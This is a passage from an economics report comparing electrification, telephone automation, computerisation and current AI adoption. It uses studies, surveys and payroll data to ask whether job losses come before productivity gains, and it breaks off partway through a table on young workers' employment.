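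Employment grew along with productivity on average, so the early adopters provide no general evidence that job losses came before productivity gains. But the result depended on firm size. Electrification raised both output and employment where firms were initially small, while productivity rose without employment growth where they were large. Fiszbein and colleagues suggest that large firms faced less competition and kept the savings as profit instead of cutting prices and selling more. The method compares places and industries, so it cannot rule out that some of the new jobs displaced jobs at factories elsewhere.

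Workers' share of factory income fell, at least at first, and the new jobs paid less on balance than those that disappeared. Factories near hydropower employed relatively more low-skilled production workers and fewer craftsmen.

Damron studied individual factories in North Carolina, where the share of cotton mills using electricity rose from 5 percent in 1905 to 83 percent in 1926. Factories that electrified increased their output and productivity relative to those that did not. They also paid higher average wages, but the best-paid workers gained most and labor's share of output fell. Damron thinks machines and energy replaced unskilled labor, which is hard to reconcile with the growth in low-skilled jobs that Fiszbein and colleagues found. The two studies cover different places and measure skill differently, one by pay and the other by occupation. Both suggest that the owners of capital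 gained more than workers, even where no jobs were lost.

### The debate on technological unemployment

By the late 1920s, economists were arguing over whether machines were eliminating jobs faster than industry could create them. John Maynard Keynes called this "technological unemployment" in 1930 and expected it to be temporary. Both sides could cite the figures for total hours worked in factories, which had stopped growing but had fallen little.

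The workers most exposed to job loss were those who moved materials. Harry Jerome estimated in *Mechanization in Industry* (1934) that handling made up more than 20 percent of the average factory's wage bill. If cranes and better layouts had halved that work, a factory would have saved about a tenth of its wages. Most of these savings depended on the new layouts, which also raised output, so the job losses and productivity gains probably arrived together.

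The Depression then made the question much harder to settle. In 1937, factories produced 3 percent more than in 1929 with 12 percent fewer hours. Some of that reduction came from shorter working weeks rather than lost jobs, and weak demand makes it difficult to isolate the effect of machines. Fiszbein and colleagues report that Miguel Morin's *The Labor Market Consequences of Electricity Adoption*, which tried to isolate that effect in the cement industry, found that electricity sharply reduced employment there. Cement was among the most concentrated industries, which fits their argument about large firms.

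### Telephone operators

The clearest evidence of what happened to displaced workers in this period comes from telephone exchanges. Operators, nearly all of them young white women, connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1920 they made up about 2 percent of working women in the United States, and their main employer, AT&T, was the largest in the country. Mechanical switching let callers dial numbers themselves. Preparations took two or three years, but the final changeover took a few minutes.

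*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses the different dates of these cutovers to measure their effects. For instance, Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, waited until 1939. The main sample covers 2,845 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940. After a cutover, the number of young operators fell immediately and permanently by 50 to 80 percent.

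Individual women were hard to trace because most changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross traced more than 27,000 operators over ten years by using family trees that amateur genealogists had linked to census records. Where possible, they compared each operator with working women of similar age and background from the same neighborhood. They also compared cities that had switched with cities that had not.

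Operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators a decade later. The difference is modest because most would have left the job anyway. Those aged 26 or over were about 7 points less likely to be working. Women who still worked were in occupations that paid about 5 percent less than the ones they would otherwise have had, and they were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. These pay comparisons use typical earnings for each occupation in 1940 rather than the women's own wages, so they would miss a pay cut within the same occupation.

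A government survey from the time covered 78 displaced telephone operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 worked in other industries. Some of the remaining third or so may have stopped working by choice. Many of those who found jobs had been unemployed for a time and earned less afterward.

Young women who reached working age after a cutover did better. Among working women aged 16 to 25, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, but the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and in secretarial work by 0.5. Much of the secretarial growth was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as evidence that employers found new uses for workers the telephone company no longer hired. The youngest women more often ended up in restaurants, which paid less.

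Cutovers removed operator jobs equal to 0.66 percent of all young women in the group, working or not. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate the change in the group's overall employment rate at +0.03 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.8 to +0.9. This is consistent with other employers replacing all of the lost jobs, but it does not quite rule out that they replaced none. Feigenbaum and Gross also could not rule out a 10 percent change in wages in either direction.

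In cities where the first years of the Depression were most severe, employment among young women did fall after cutovers. So the machine's effect on total employment also depended on whether other local businesses were hiring.

At the telephone company, job losses and higher labor productivity almost certainly happened together, since far fewer operators could handle the same local calls. Some of the work passed to callers, whose unpaid dialing does not count in hours worked. Customers gained little, because telephone rates usually went up after an exchange switched to dialing, and dialing saved less than an hour and a half a year per business telephone.

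The productivity gain would have been too small to notice in national statistics. The telephone industry employed about 135,000 operators in 1920, in a workforce of roughly 40 million, so eliminating all their jobs without losing any output would have raised output per worker by about 0.3 percent. The job losses would not have been visible in the national number of operators either. That number rose to 182,000 in 1930 and was still 153,000 in 1940, because telephone use was growing and many places still had manual exchanges. Between 1920 and 1940, the share of operators who were young white American-born women fell from 68 to 28 percent.

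### How far the comparison with AI goes

The often-quoted delay of about forty years is counted from the first generating stations to the 1920s. In 1881, most factories could not have bought the electricity they needed, nor machines designed to run on individual motors (unit drive). If the count starts when unit drive became common, around 1920, there was hardly any delay. An estimate for AI would also depend on the starting point, which could be the first neural networks, ChatGPT or the first agents that could complete a day's work.

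Delays also varied widely between industries. Printers switched quickly to individual motors, while AT&T did not convert its last manual exchanges until 1978, more than eighty years after the invention of mechanical switching. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, explain that nearly every other part of AT&T's business had developed around its operators, so the company first had to adapt both the business and the machines. Even then, mechanical switching paid off only in larger markets. In North Carolina, Damron found that factories owned by corporations were more likely to electrify than those owned by individuals or partnerships, probably because corporations could raise money more easily. Proximity to a hydroelectric plant helped only within about 30 kilometers.

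David (1989), in *Computer And Dynamo*, a longer version of his argument, stressed that such transitions depend on circumstances and earlier choices, and he did not propose a fixed timetable. There is also a selection problem, because economists study electricity because it eventually raised productivity, and a technology that never will can look the same after twenty years. A long delay is therefore a reason for patience but not evidence that a gain is coming.

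Whether job losses come before productivity gains depends mostly on what the new machine replaces. The first factory motors replaced steam engines, and the loom workers stayed at their looms. Manufacturers could save much labor only after they had reorganized their factories, which is also when output per hour rose. A telephone dial, by contrast, took over an operator's main task as soon as it was connected. AI that helps an engineer redesign a production line is more like the motor, while AI that answers customers' calls is more like the dial.

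## Computers, 1970–2007: output, productivity and jobs

American companies bought computers for more than two decades before productivity growth picked up, and some kinds of office and factory work declined during that time. The computer era is therefore a more promising precedent than electricity for job losses that precede a measured productivity gain. But total hours worked grew quickly during the productivity boom of the late 1990s and stopped growing only after 2000.

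### Slow growth, a boom and a slowdown

Labor productivity in American businesses outside farming grew by 1.6 percent a year from 1974 to 1995, 3.2 percent from 1995 to 2004 and 1.7 percent from 2004 to 2012, according to a chart by the economist Daniel Sichel. It had grown by 2.8 percent a year from 1947 to 1973, so the first slowdown began when companies still had few computers.

Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2007), in *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence*, reviewed the explanations for Solow's paradox. The simplest is that there were too few computers to matter. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated in 1994 that computers made up less than 1 percent of the value of all inputs between 1980 and 1992, and contributed 0.21 percentage points of the 2.27 percent annual growth in output. Robert Gordon argued that extra speed and memory did less and less for users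 and that much of what people did on computers produced nothing. Unmeasured software investment also lowered the official figures, but mostly in the late 1990s, when measured growth was already fast.

From 1995 to 2000, the price of information technology (IT) fell by 7.3 percent a year as computer chips improved. Companies that made IT equipment could produce more with the same inputs, and companies in all industries could give their staff more equipment. Labor productivity growth was 1.21 percentage points higher than in 1973–95. Jorgenson and colleagues attribute 0.34 points of the increase (roughly a quarter) to making IT and 0.61 points (roughly half) to using it.

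Byrne, Oliner and Sichel compared longer periods in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (2013). The table shows how many percentage points each source added to annual growth in output per hour.

| Source of growth | 1974–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using more IT per hour worked | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| TFP growth in making IT | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| TFP growth in other businesses | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

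IT accounts for a smaller share of the improvement here because the middle column includes the years after 2000, when much of the gain came from other sources. The contribution from making IT is still large for industries that never produced as much as 7 percent of business output.

After 2004, growth from IT and growth from other businesses both declined. The slowdown began before the financial crisis, though the slow recovery may have prolonged it. Much IT manufacturing also moved abroad. Gordon concluded that the IT revolution was largely over, while Byrne and colleagues thought further gains might follow after a pause. The later period looks worse with data to 2015. *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (Murray, 2017) put growth in the business sector at only 1.3 percent a year.

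The boom began before the official statistics showed it. In early 1997, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that productivity had grown by 0.8 percent in 1996. A year later it had raised that figure to 1.9 percent, partly because a new survey showed that people had worked fewer hours than it had thought. By 2007, its estimate for 1996 was 2.7 percent.

### Hours worked during and after the boom

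Jorgenson and colleagues also estimated hours worked and output for the private economy, including the services people get from housing and durable goods such as cars.

| | 1995–2000 | 2000–05 |
|---|---|---|
| Output, growth per year | 4.77% | 2.93% |
| Hours worked, growth per year | 2.07% | −0.16% |
| Output per hour, growth per year | 2.70% | 3.09% |
| IT investment, growth per year | 22.2% | 1.7% |
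| IT's share of the speed-up since 1973–95 | almost 80% | 24% |

IT contributed most to productivity in the late 1990s. Output grew faster than productivity in those years, so employers needed about 11 percent more hours of work over five years. After 2000, hours fell slightly and productivity grew even faster than before, but companies had almost stopped increasing their spending on IT.

The second period is therefore weak evidence that computers were replacing people. Capital per hour rose mainly because hours stopped growing, not because companies were investing more. Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007) discuss another explanation, popular in the business press, that companies restructured and cut costs to restore profits. Managers under that pressure might cut staff and raise output per hour without any new technology.

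Hours have continued to grow more slowly than before 2000. *Industry growth patterns* (2025), a Bureau of Labor Statistics article on industries whose output grew quickly, found that many had expanded through rapid productivity gains and fewer by adding hours. It cannot show what happened to workers in other industries.

### The rise and fall of routine work

Total hours can grow while particular occupations decline. Economists call work routine if it follows set procedures, which makes it easier to automate or to move to a country with lower wages. Foote and Ryan (2014), in *Labor Market Polarization Over the Business Cycle*, assembled employment figures from 1947 to 2013 for routine manual jobs in factories and construction and routine "cognitive" jobs in offices and sales.

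Routine manual jobs shrank as a share of employment throughout the period, even before businesses had many computers, although the number of these jobs generally rose. Clerical and sales jobs grew as a share of employment until about 1970, then held steady and eventually declined. Because the workforce was growing, the number of clerks and salespeople rose even while their share held steady. Their number fell sharply only in the Great Recession of 2007–09.

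However, office workers' job prospects had begun to worsen earlier. From about 1980 to the early 2000s, unemployment among clerical and sales workers rose relative to the national rate. This is some evidence of displacement before the productivity boom, although this large group of occupations was still growing. Foreign competition may also have caused part of the rise in relative unemployment.

Foote and Ryan found that unemployed routine workers without college degrees rarely moved into low-skill service jobs or high-skill ones. They mostly returned to routine work or stopped looking for a job. The survey data could not show how long they stayed out, so some may have started looking again a month later. Over the longer run, groups of men who had specialized in routine work in the late 1970s became much less likely to have or seek a job. In Avent's account, people who lose routine jobs take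 worse ones, and the productivity gain shrinks. If they leave the workforce altogether, the loss of their jobs should show up in output per hour more clearly than that account implies.

### Routine jobs and recessions

Jaimovich and Siu (2020), in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, compared employment in routine and non-routine occupations across business cycles. Essentially all of the job losses in routine occupations over about 35 years occurred during economic downturns. These jobs did not return when output recovered, and Jaimovich and Siu found that this could account for the slow recovery of total employment after recent recessions.

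They explain the pattern with a model in which employers and workers search for each other and keep a job going as long as both gain from it. An invented example shows how a slow change in technology can cause a sudden job loss. Suppose a clerk is worth 10 a year more to an employer than the best available software, and the gap shrinks by 1 a year. After six years the gap is 4, and the clerk still has a job. A recession then reduces the value of the clerk's work by 5, so the employer ends the job. When business recovers two years later, a clerk would be worth 2 more than the software, but that may not cover the cost of hiring and training one.

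This history is behind Goldman Sachs's expectation that AI will displace workers mostly during recessions. Foote and Ryan agree that recessions hit routine workers hardest but doubt that the long-run decline of routine jobs is the main reason. Factories and construction firms have always cut many jobs in recessions because their output swings so much. Foote and Ryan estimated how employment followed GDP, manufacturing output and home building between 1947 and 1985, and used the results to predict employment in the next three recessions. For routine manual workers, the old relationship predicted the later losses about as well as one estimated from recent data, so those losses didn't require a new explanation.

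Robots could not easily replace builders, and companies could not move building sites abroad, so routine construction jobs kept growing until the Great Recession. Yet construction workers also lost jobs in bursts during downturns. Highly skilled workers became more vulnerable to recessions too, even though the long-run trend favored them. Foote and Ryan add that GDP itself recovered slowly after recent recessions, so "slow" may describe the recoveries better than "jobless".

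Their criticism is less convincing for office and sales jobs, because even a model based on recent decades failed to predict how many of these jobs disappeared in the Great Recession. However, employment in these occupations was already moving closely with GDP by the early 1970s, before their share of employment began to fall, which counts against Jaimovich and Siu. Clerical work is closer than bricklaying to the work AI can do.

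Productivity did not always rise when these jobs disappeared. Output per hour grew by 4.3 percent in 2002 and 3.6 percent in 2009, close in time to the job losses. But after the recession of 1990–91, it grew by only 0.7 percent in 1994 and 1.1 percent in 1995, and the productivity boom began about five years after the job losses of 1991. This is the computer era's best example of job losses preceding productivity gains, but only if computers caused those losses.

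### Factories that used computers heavily

The growth accounts attribute part of the boom to using IT, but they assume that the equipment was worth its cost. Testing whether heavy users became more productive requires comparing them with those that used IT less.

Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014), in *Return of the Solow Paradox*, did this for 387 American manufacturing industries from 1980 to 2009. They measured how much of each industry's capital spending went on computers, averaged over six years between 1977 and 2007, and then estimated:

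log outcome = industry effect + year effect + (β for that year × computer intensity)

The industry effect removes permanent differences between industries, and the year effect removes anything that affected all industries equally, such as a national recession. β shows how far an industry one standard deviation above average in computer intensity had moved ahead of the average industry since 1980. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated β separately for output per worker, output and employment.

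Output per worker grew about 10 percent more per decade in these computer-intensive industries, but nearly all of the difference came from the 28 industries that made computers. Among the rest, heavy computer users were at most a few percent ahead in the late 1990s and had no lead by 2009.

Computer spending might be a poor guide to how modern a factory is, so Acemoglu and colleagues also used surveys from 1988 and 1993 covering 17 advanced technologies, including robots and computer-controlled machine tools. In the 120 industries with suitable data, heavy users of these technologies did raise output per worker faster than the others through the 1980s and 1990s. The advantage stopped growing after 1999.

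That gain came from employment falling faster than output. Between 1992 and 1996, output in the industries that made the most use of advanced technologies dropped sharply relative to output elsewhere and did not rebound. Output in industries that spent heavily on computers also fell relative to other industries during the 1990s. Employment fell even further in both groups. If an industry's output falls from 100 to 90 while its workforce falls from 100 to 80, output per worker rises by 12.5 percent.

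Acemoglu and colleagues found relative declines in both quantity and sales revenue in the industries using computers, which is hard to reconcile with a successful technology. If computers had cut costs, these industries should have sold more at lower prices. Revenue might still have fallen if customers did not want much more of the product, but quantity would not have. If statisticians had missed improvements in quality, they would have underestimated quantity but not revenue.

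Baker's arithmetic still holds in this case, since output per worker rose as jobs disappeared, but there was no additional output that could compensate the people who lost them. However, all of these figures are relative, so an industry that fell behind others may still have produced more than it did in 1980.

Computers may not be to blame for the losses. The comparison does not control for imports, which could have reduced output and raised average productivity by closing the least productive factories. It also misses benefits that all industries shared, and it leaves out shops, banks and other services. Earlier research by Kevin Stiroh had found that IT-intensive industries became more productive in the 1990s, possibly more so in manufacturing than elsewhere. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that computers may have transformed services or spread too widely for their method to capture. They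 also point out that the relative job losses stopped around 2000, which does not fit the view that computers caused weak demand for labor after that.

### How the three views fit the record

Before 1995, the national figures best fit the view that job losses come late or stay small. Clerical workers' prospects worsened, but their numbers kept growing, and companies had too few computers to change national productivity much. Figures from the late 1990s fit that view even better, because output per hour and total hours rose together while computer spending was at its peak.

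From 2000 to 2005, hours worked fell while productivity grew fast, as Baker's argument requires. Together with the preceding boom, this also resembles Goldman's sequence of productivity gains followed by job cuts in a recession. But IT investment was weak after 2000, which makes it doubtful that computers caused those cuts.

The manufacturing industries that used advanced technologies most heavily are the closest example of workers losing out without a gain. Their output per worker rose as employment fell, so the losses did not come first by that measure. But additional output, the measure that matters for compensating workers, had still not appeared by 2009.

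## What firms that adopt AI report about output and staff

Industry averages combine companies that use a technology with companies that don't, which is one reason the effects of computers were so hard to measure. Surveys of individual firms allow a closer comparison. In most surveys, firms that use AI report small productivity gains so far and almost no change in staff. The main exception is American factories that adopted AI by 2021, where productivity and employment both seem to have fallen at first.

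### Early adopters in American manufacturing

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied these factories in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, using a 2021 Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 plants and an earlier one that recorded AI use in 2017 at about 55,000 manufacturing firms. One of the four researchers, Erik Brynjolfsson, also helped develop the J-curve model. Factory AI at the time included cameras that spot defects, software that predicts when a machine will fail, and self-guided vehicles. About 23 percent of plants used any AI in 2021. Both surveys predate generative AI such as ChatGPT, so the results may not carry over to it.

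McElheran and colleagues scored each plant or firm on how much AI it used. The table shows the difference associated with a score one standard deviation higher.

| Comparison | Productivity | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Similar plants, 2021 | TFP 1.3% lower | Not reported |
| Plants whose AI use depended on expertise, 2021 | TFP 44% lower | 43% lower |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | TFP 2% lower | Not reported |
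| Surviving firms, growth from 2017 to 2021 | Sales per worker grew 0.3% more | Grew 0.8% more |

The first comparison adjusts for size, industry, other software, management practices, age and equipment, but plants that chose AI may still have differed from the rest in ways the survey did not record. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI, which is evidence against the idea that struggling plants turned to AI for help.

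To get closer to cause and effect, the researchers looked for something that influenced AI use but had no other connection with productivity. The survey asked managers what had prevented or delayed their use of AI, and 12 percent named a lack of AI expertise. Plants that did not name it scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on AI use, and they produced about 6 percent less than similar plants with the same number of workers. If expertise affects productivity only through AI, that small difference in AI use must explain the whole shortfall. The effect of a full standard deviation is then:

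difference in productivity ÷ difference in AI use = −0.064 ÷ 0.083 = −0.77

These figures are in logarithms, so −0.77 means a 54 percent fall in output per worker. The 44 percent fall in TFP also accounts for equipment.

Dividing by 0.083 multiplies any error by twelve. If plants that did not report lacking expertise were 1 percent less productive for some unrelated reason, the method would wrongly attribute a loss of about 12 percent to AI. For example, managers who complained of lacking AI expertise may have looked into new technology more seriously, and run better plants, than managers who had never thought about AI and so had no reason to complain. McElheran and colleagues tested their assumption on small custom workshops and single-plant firms, where a reported lack of expertise made no clear difference to AI use. It made no clear difference to productivity there either, which supports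 their assumption but doesn't prove it.

The 44 percent loss also applies only to plants that used AI because they happened to have the expertise, about 3 percent of the sample. A loss of 1 or 2 percent is a better guide to the typical adopter, although errors in measuring AI use may make those estimates too small. Estimated productivity was lower under all three methods, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The estimate of job losses depends entirely on the method with the divisor of 0.083. This is the most direct evidence that AI can reduce staff and productivity at the same time, but it is not strong.

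### Why productivity fell, and whether it recovered

The losses were concentrated in plants more than 25 years old. When these plants adopted AI, they dropped management routines that had worked well, such as having shop-floor workers review performance figures and making sure they knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues estimate that dropping these routines accounts for roughly half of the older plants' loss. Plants also accumulated more half-finished goods and bought more robots, both signs of a disrupted production line.

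In the original J-curve model, output only appears to fall, because statisticians don't count the assets that firms are building. McElheran and colleagues think that most of the loss in these factories was real. If so, there was no hidden income that could have compensated the workers who left. But the company as a whole may have done better than the plant that used AI. When one plant used AI, output per worker was about 40 percent higher at the company's other plants that did not use it, according to an estimate that relies on the same survey question about expertise.

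Firms that were using AI in 2017 later grew faster than others. By 2021, a firm one standard deviation higher in AI use had added 0.8 percent more employment, while total manufacturing employment fell by 1.5 percent. But its sales per worker had grown by only 0.3 percent more, compared with an earlier loss of about 2 percent in total factor productivity. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the average adopter had probably not made up the earlier loss.

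These growth figures also leave out firms that closed. Suppose ten firms with 100 workers each adopt AI. Two fail, and the other eight each grow to 105 workers. A study of the survivors would find employment growth of 5 percent, although total employment across the ten firms fell from 1,000 to 840. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that their later results probably look too favorable for this kind of reason.

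In an April 2025 version, McElheran and colleagues called their evidence causal and put the loss at around 60 percentage points. In the December version, they put it at 44 percent and no longer claim a definitive causal estimate. The larger figure was probably the same result, −0.587 in logarithms, not yet converted to a percentage. They also raised the share of older plants' losses that they attribute to abandoned management routines from about a third to about half.

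### How many firms use AI now

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25.0 percent of American workplaces use AI, according to Goldman Sachs's December tracker, which draws on a regular Census Bureau survey. A total of 28.2 percent expect to be using it in six months. Adoption has been 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months earlier.

Part of the apparent growth comes from a change in the survey question. Until November 2025 the survey asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and many firms that used it only for office work presumably answered no. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the survey now asks about AI "in any business function". The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* reports that the new wording immediately raised the measured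 rate from about 10 percent to 17 percent. So about 7 points of the 15-point rise from 10 to 25 percent come from the new wording, and the other 8 come from growth since then.

Large firms are more likely to use AI, so AI-using firms employ a disproportionate share of workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that these firms employed 32 percent of workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports a survey of individuals in which about 41 percent used generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of them may have used a chatbot without their employer's knowledge.

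A survey of American executives in the same month put the adoption rate at 78 percent. It counted a firm as a user if it had any technology on a list that included image creation, data processing and robots. A group defined so broadly includes both an insurer that has rebuilt its claims department and a builder who occasionally writes an email with a chatbot, so the average effect across it is likely to be small.

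### What executives report and expect

The 78 percent comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026. The researchers worked with the central banks of the United States, Britain and Germany and with a university in Australia. About 89 percent of the executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity (sales per employee) over the previous three years, and more than 90 percent said it had not affected employment.

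| | Productivity, past three years | Jobs, past three years | Productivity, next three years | Jobs, next three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +0.2 to 0.3% | −0.09% | +2.3% | −1.2% |
| Britain | +0.2 to 0.3% | −0.14% | +1.9% | −1.4% |
| Germany | +0.2 to 0.3% | +0.07% | +0.9% | Small fall |
| Australia | +0.5% | +0.32% | +0.9% | Little change |
| All four | +0.3% | About 0 | +1.4% | −0.7% |

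In Germany and Australia, executives on average reported slightly higher productivity and slightly more staff, as one would expect if AI were helping firms grow. British and American firms reported small job losses, but these were smaller in percentage terms than their productivity gains. None of the four countries' averages shows job losses without a productivity gain.

Executives expect larger effects in the future. Those in America think that over three years AI will raise their sales per employee by 2.3 percent and reduce their staff by 1.2 percent, which implies about 1 percent more output. They expect the job losses and the productivity gain in the same period, as Baker's arithmetic requires, and about half of the gain to come from extra output. Across the four countries, a 0.7 percent cut would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs. Most of these losses might never appear in layoff statistics,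 since British firms that expect to shrink plan to make about two thirds of the reduction by hiring less.

British hotels and restaurants expect AI to reduce their staff by 1.8 percent, one of the largest falls in any industry, but they expect much smaller productivity gains than information or administrative firms do. If output per worker rises by less than employment falls, total output must fall. These managers may expect to lose some customers by replacing waiters with ordering screens, or they may have answered two difficult questions inconsistently.

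These executives have been good at predicting their own sales and employment a year ahead. Judging the effect of AI is harder because it requires knowing what would have happened without it. The survey's answer categories were also broad. Yotzov and colleagues counted every "small" effect as 2.5 percent and every "large" one as 7.5 percent. A manager whose firm had gained half a percent might well have chosen "no impact". The survey also leaves out jobs at companies that don't exist yet. American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

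*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives, also found little sign that AI would soon reduce total employment. Larger companies expected to cut staff because of AI, while smaller ones expected modest growth. Routine clerical jobs were declining, and demand for skilled technical staff was rising relative to other jobs. A clerk at a large company could therefore lose their job even if total employment did not change.

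### Job cuts made before AI does the work

If many firms had already cut jobs in anticipation of AI, executives should report lower employment and no productivity gain. The American averages don't show this pattern, though some firms could still fit it. Managers may also not count a cautious hiring freeze as an effect of AI.

The business researcher Mark Ma describes more direct evidence in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026). His team collected hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by American public companies over five years, along with company accounts and millions of employee reviews from the website Glassdoor. Announcements of AI investment and of AI-related job cuts rose together. Some companies laid people off before they invested, to free up money for AI. Those workers lost their jobs before the technology could have produced anything,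 but Ma does not say how many companies did this.

Block's share price jumped when it announced job cuts, but share prices barely moved on average after such announcements. Managers who cut staff early to please the stock market were usually disappointed, which should discourage others from doing the same.

Ma also found that companies whose employees wrote more favorably about AI tended to be more productive, while managers' optimism about AI had no measurable link with productivity. Ma concludes that layoffs make the remaining staff afraid of AI, and that this fear cancels out the gains. If that is right, early job cuts help delay the productivity gain that was supposed to justify them. But the study is correlational. Employees at a failing company have other reasons to be gloomy, and a company may lay people off because it is unproductive.

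HCAMag's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative* reports that the share of Glassdoor reviews mentioning AI that were positive about it fell from 81 percent in 2019 to 43 percent in 2026. Many of the reviewers who mentioned AI in 2019 had probably chosen to work with it, so they are not very comparable to those in 2026.

Companies' public explanations for layoffs are even harder to interpret. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 0.13 percent of American jobs. The monthly count from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas reached a record 38,579 in May 2026 and then fell to 1,265 in October, as Lichtenberg reports. AI did not become less capable of replacing people over those months, and more firms were using it, so the announcements probably depend more on a few large employers and on which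 explanation is in fashion. By November, "market and economic conditions" had overtaken AI as the most common reason companies gave for the year's cuts. Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm suggested in April that the money for these jobs was going to AI even where AI was not doing the work.

In the best-known case of a company reversing its AI job cuts, the Swedish payments company Klarna replaced many employees with chatbots and then had to hire people again because the quality was poor, according to McElheran and colleagues. According to the headline of the news article they cite, over half of British businesses that had replaced workers with AI regretted it. A company that regrets its cuts may still find it cheaper not to rehire. Productivity statistics may also miss poor service. If a chatbot handles as many inquiries as the staff did but solves fewer, recorded output per worker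 rises until customers start to leave.

### Danish workplaces with and without chatbots

Administrative records can show what happened to jobs without relying on managers' accounts. Humlum and Vestergaard (*Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations that AI chatbots could affect strongly, including customer support, software development, accounting and office work. Danish employers can hire and fire about as easily as American ones, so any effect on staffing should have had a chance to appear.

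About 43 percent of the workplaces encouraged staff to use chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes at these workplaces after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 with changes at workplaces that did not encourage it. By December 2024, total hours had changed similarly in both groups, and the estimates rule out a difference of more than 2 percent. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect on the pay or hours of individual users, even among people who said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day.

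Young workers lost ground in several of these occupations, as payroll studies have also found in the United States, but not because their own employers had adopted chatbots. The early-career share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from roughly 8 percent. Allowing for the margin of error, workplaces that encouraged chatbots could explain at most 0.14 points of that decline.

This is good evidence against rapid displacement by chatbots that firms were using, but much weaker evidence against cuts made in anticipation of AI. Suppose a law firm that has not introduced AI stops recruiting graduates because its partners expect to need fewer of them. The firm would count as a non-adopter in the study, and its hiring freeze would make the adopters look better by comparison. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest hiring freezes in anticipation of AI as one possible reason for the decline in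 young workers' jobs, alongside general economic conditions.

The study also has no findings on output, because the company accounts available to the researchers ended in 2022. The staffing records end in December 2024, before companies had capable AI agents. Repeating the study with 2026 data could produce different results.

### From faster tasks to more productive firms

Controlled experiments have found large gains when people use AI for tasks such as writing or customer support, but executives report an average gain of only 0.3 percent for the whole firm. Both findings can be right, because speeding up a task affects a company's results only after several intermediate stages.

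Suppose drafting documents takes up a fifth of an employee's time. A chatbot that makes drafting 30 percent quicker frees 6 percent of that employee's hours. If half of the staff do this kind of work, the firm frees 3 percent of all its hours. If the firm turns half of the freed time into something it can sell, output per hour rises by about 1.5 percent. A large time saving in an experiment can therefore shrink to roughly the gain that executives expect over the next three years.

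The Danish survey gives some idea of the size of these losses. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, provided a company version and trained people to use it, 19 percent of staff reported saving more than an hour a day. If each of them saved exactly one hour of a seven-and-a-half-hour day, the workplace would free about 2.5 percent of its working time. Time saved by the remaining staff would raise this figure, but Humlum and Vestergaard think people may overestimate how much time they save.

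Eighty-five percent of users spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some of these tasks existed only because of the chatbot, such as checking its answers or writing rules for its use. At workplaces with AI initiatives, about 17 percent of users had taken on new work of this kind, and so had some colleagues who had never used a chatbot. This new work protects jobs in the short run but uses up part of the productivity gain.

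Delays at the next stage of work can also limit output. A lawyer who drafts a contract in half the time still has to wait for the client to read it. In a factory, speeding up one machine can disrupt all the others, which may be why McElheran and colleagues found losses for whole plants while experiments on single tasks found gains. A company can remove such obstacles, but this requires slow and expensive reorganization, as the switch to electric motors once did.

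A gain for one firm is not always a gain for the economy. If AI-written advertising wins customers from a competitor, the firm's sales per employee rise, even if the two companies together sell no more than before. The competitor may then lay people off. In a survey like that of Yotzov and colleagues, the first company would report a productivity gain from AI, while the second, which had never used AI, would probably blame poor sales for its job losses.

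## Which workers have lost ground so far

In the United States, the clearest losses are among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations where AI can do much of the work, such as software development and customer support. Employers have mostly hired fewer of these workers rather than dismissing them. Company surveys can easily miss this because managers rarely count the people they didn't hire. Several independent studies have found weaker hiring, but economists disagree about how large the decline is and how much of it AI has caused.

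### What the payroll records show

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million American workers. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into fifths by AI exposure, mainly using an AI model's ratings of how susceptible each task is to automation by a language model. The table shows how employment changed between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026.

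| Workers in the sample | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth | +4% |
| Ages 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
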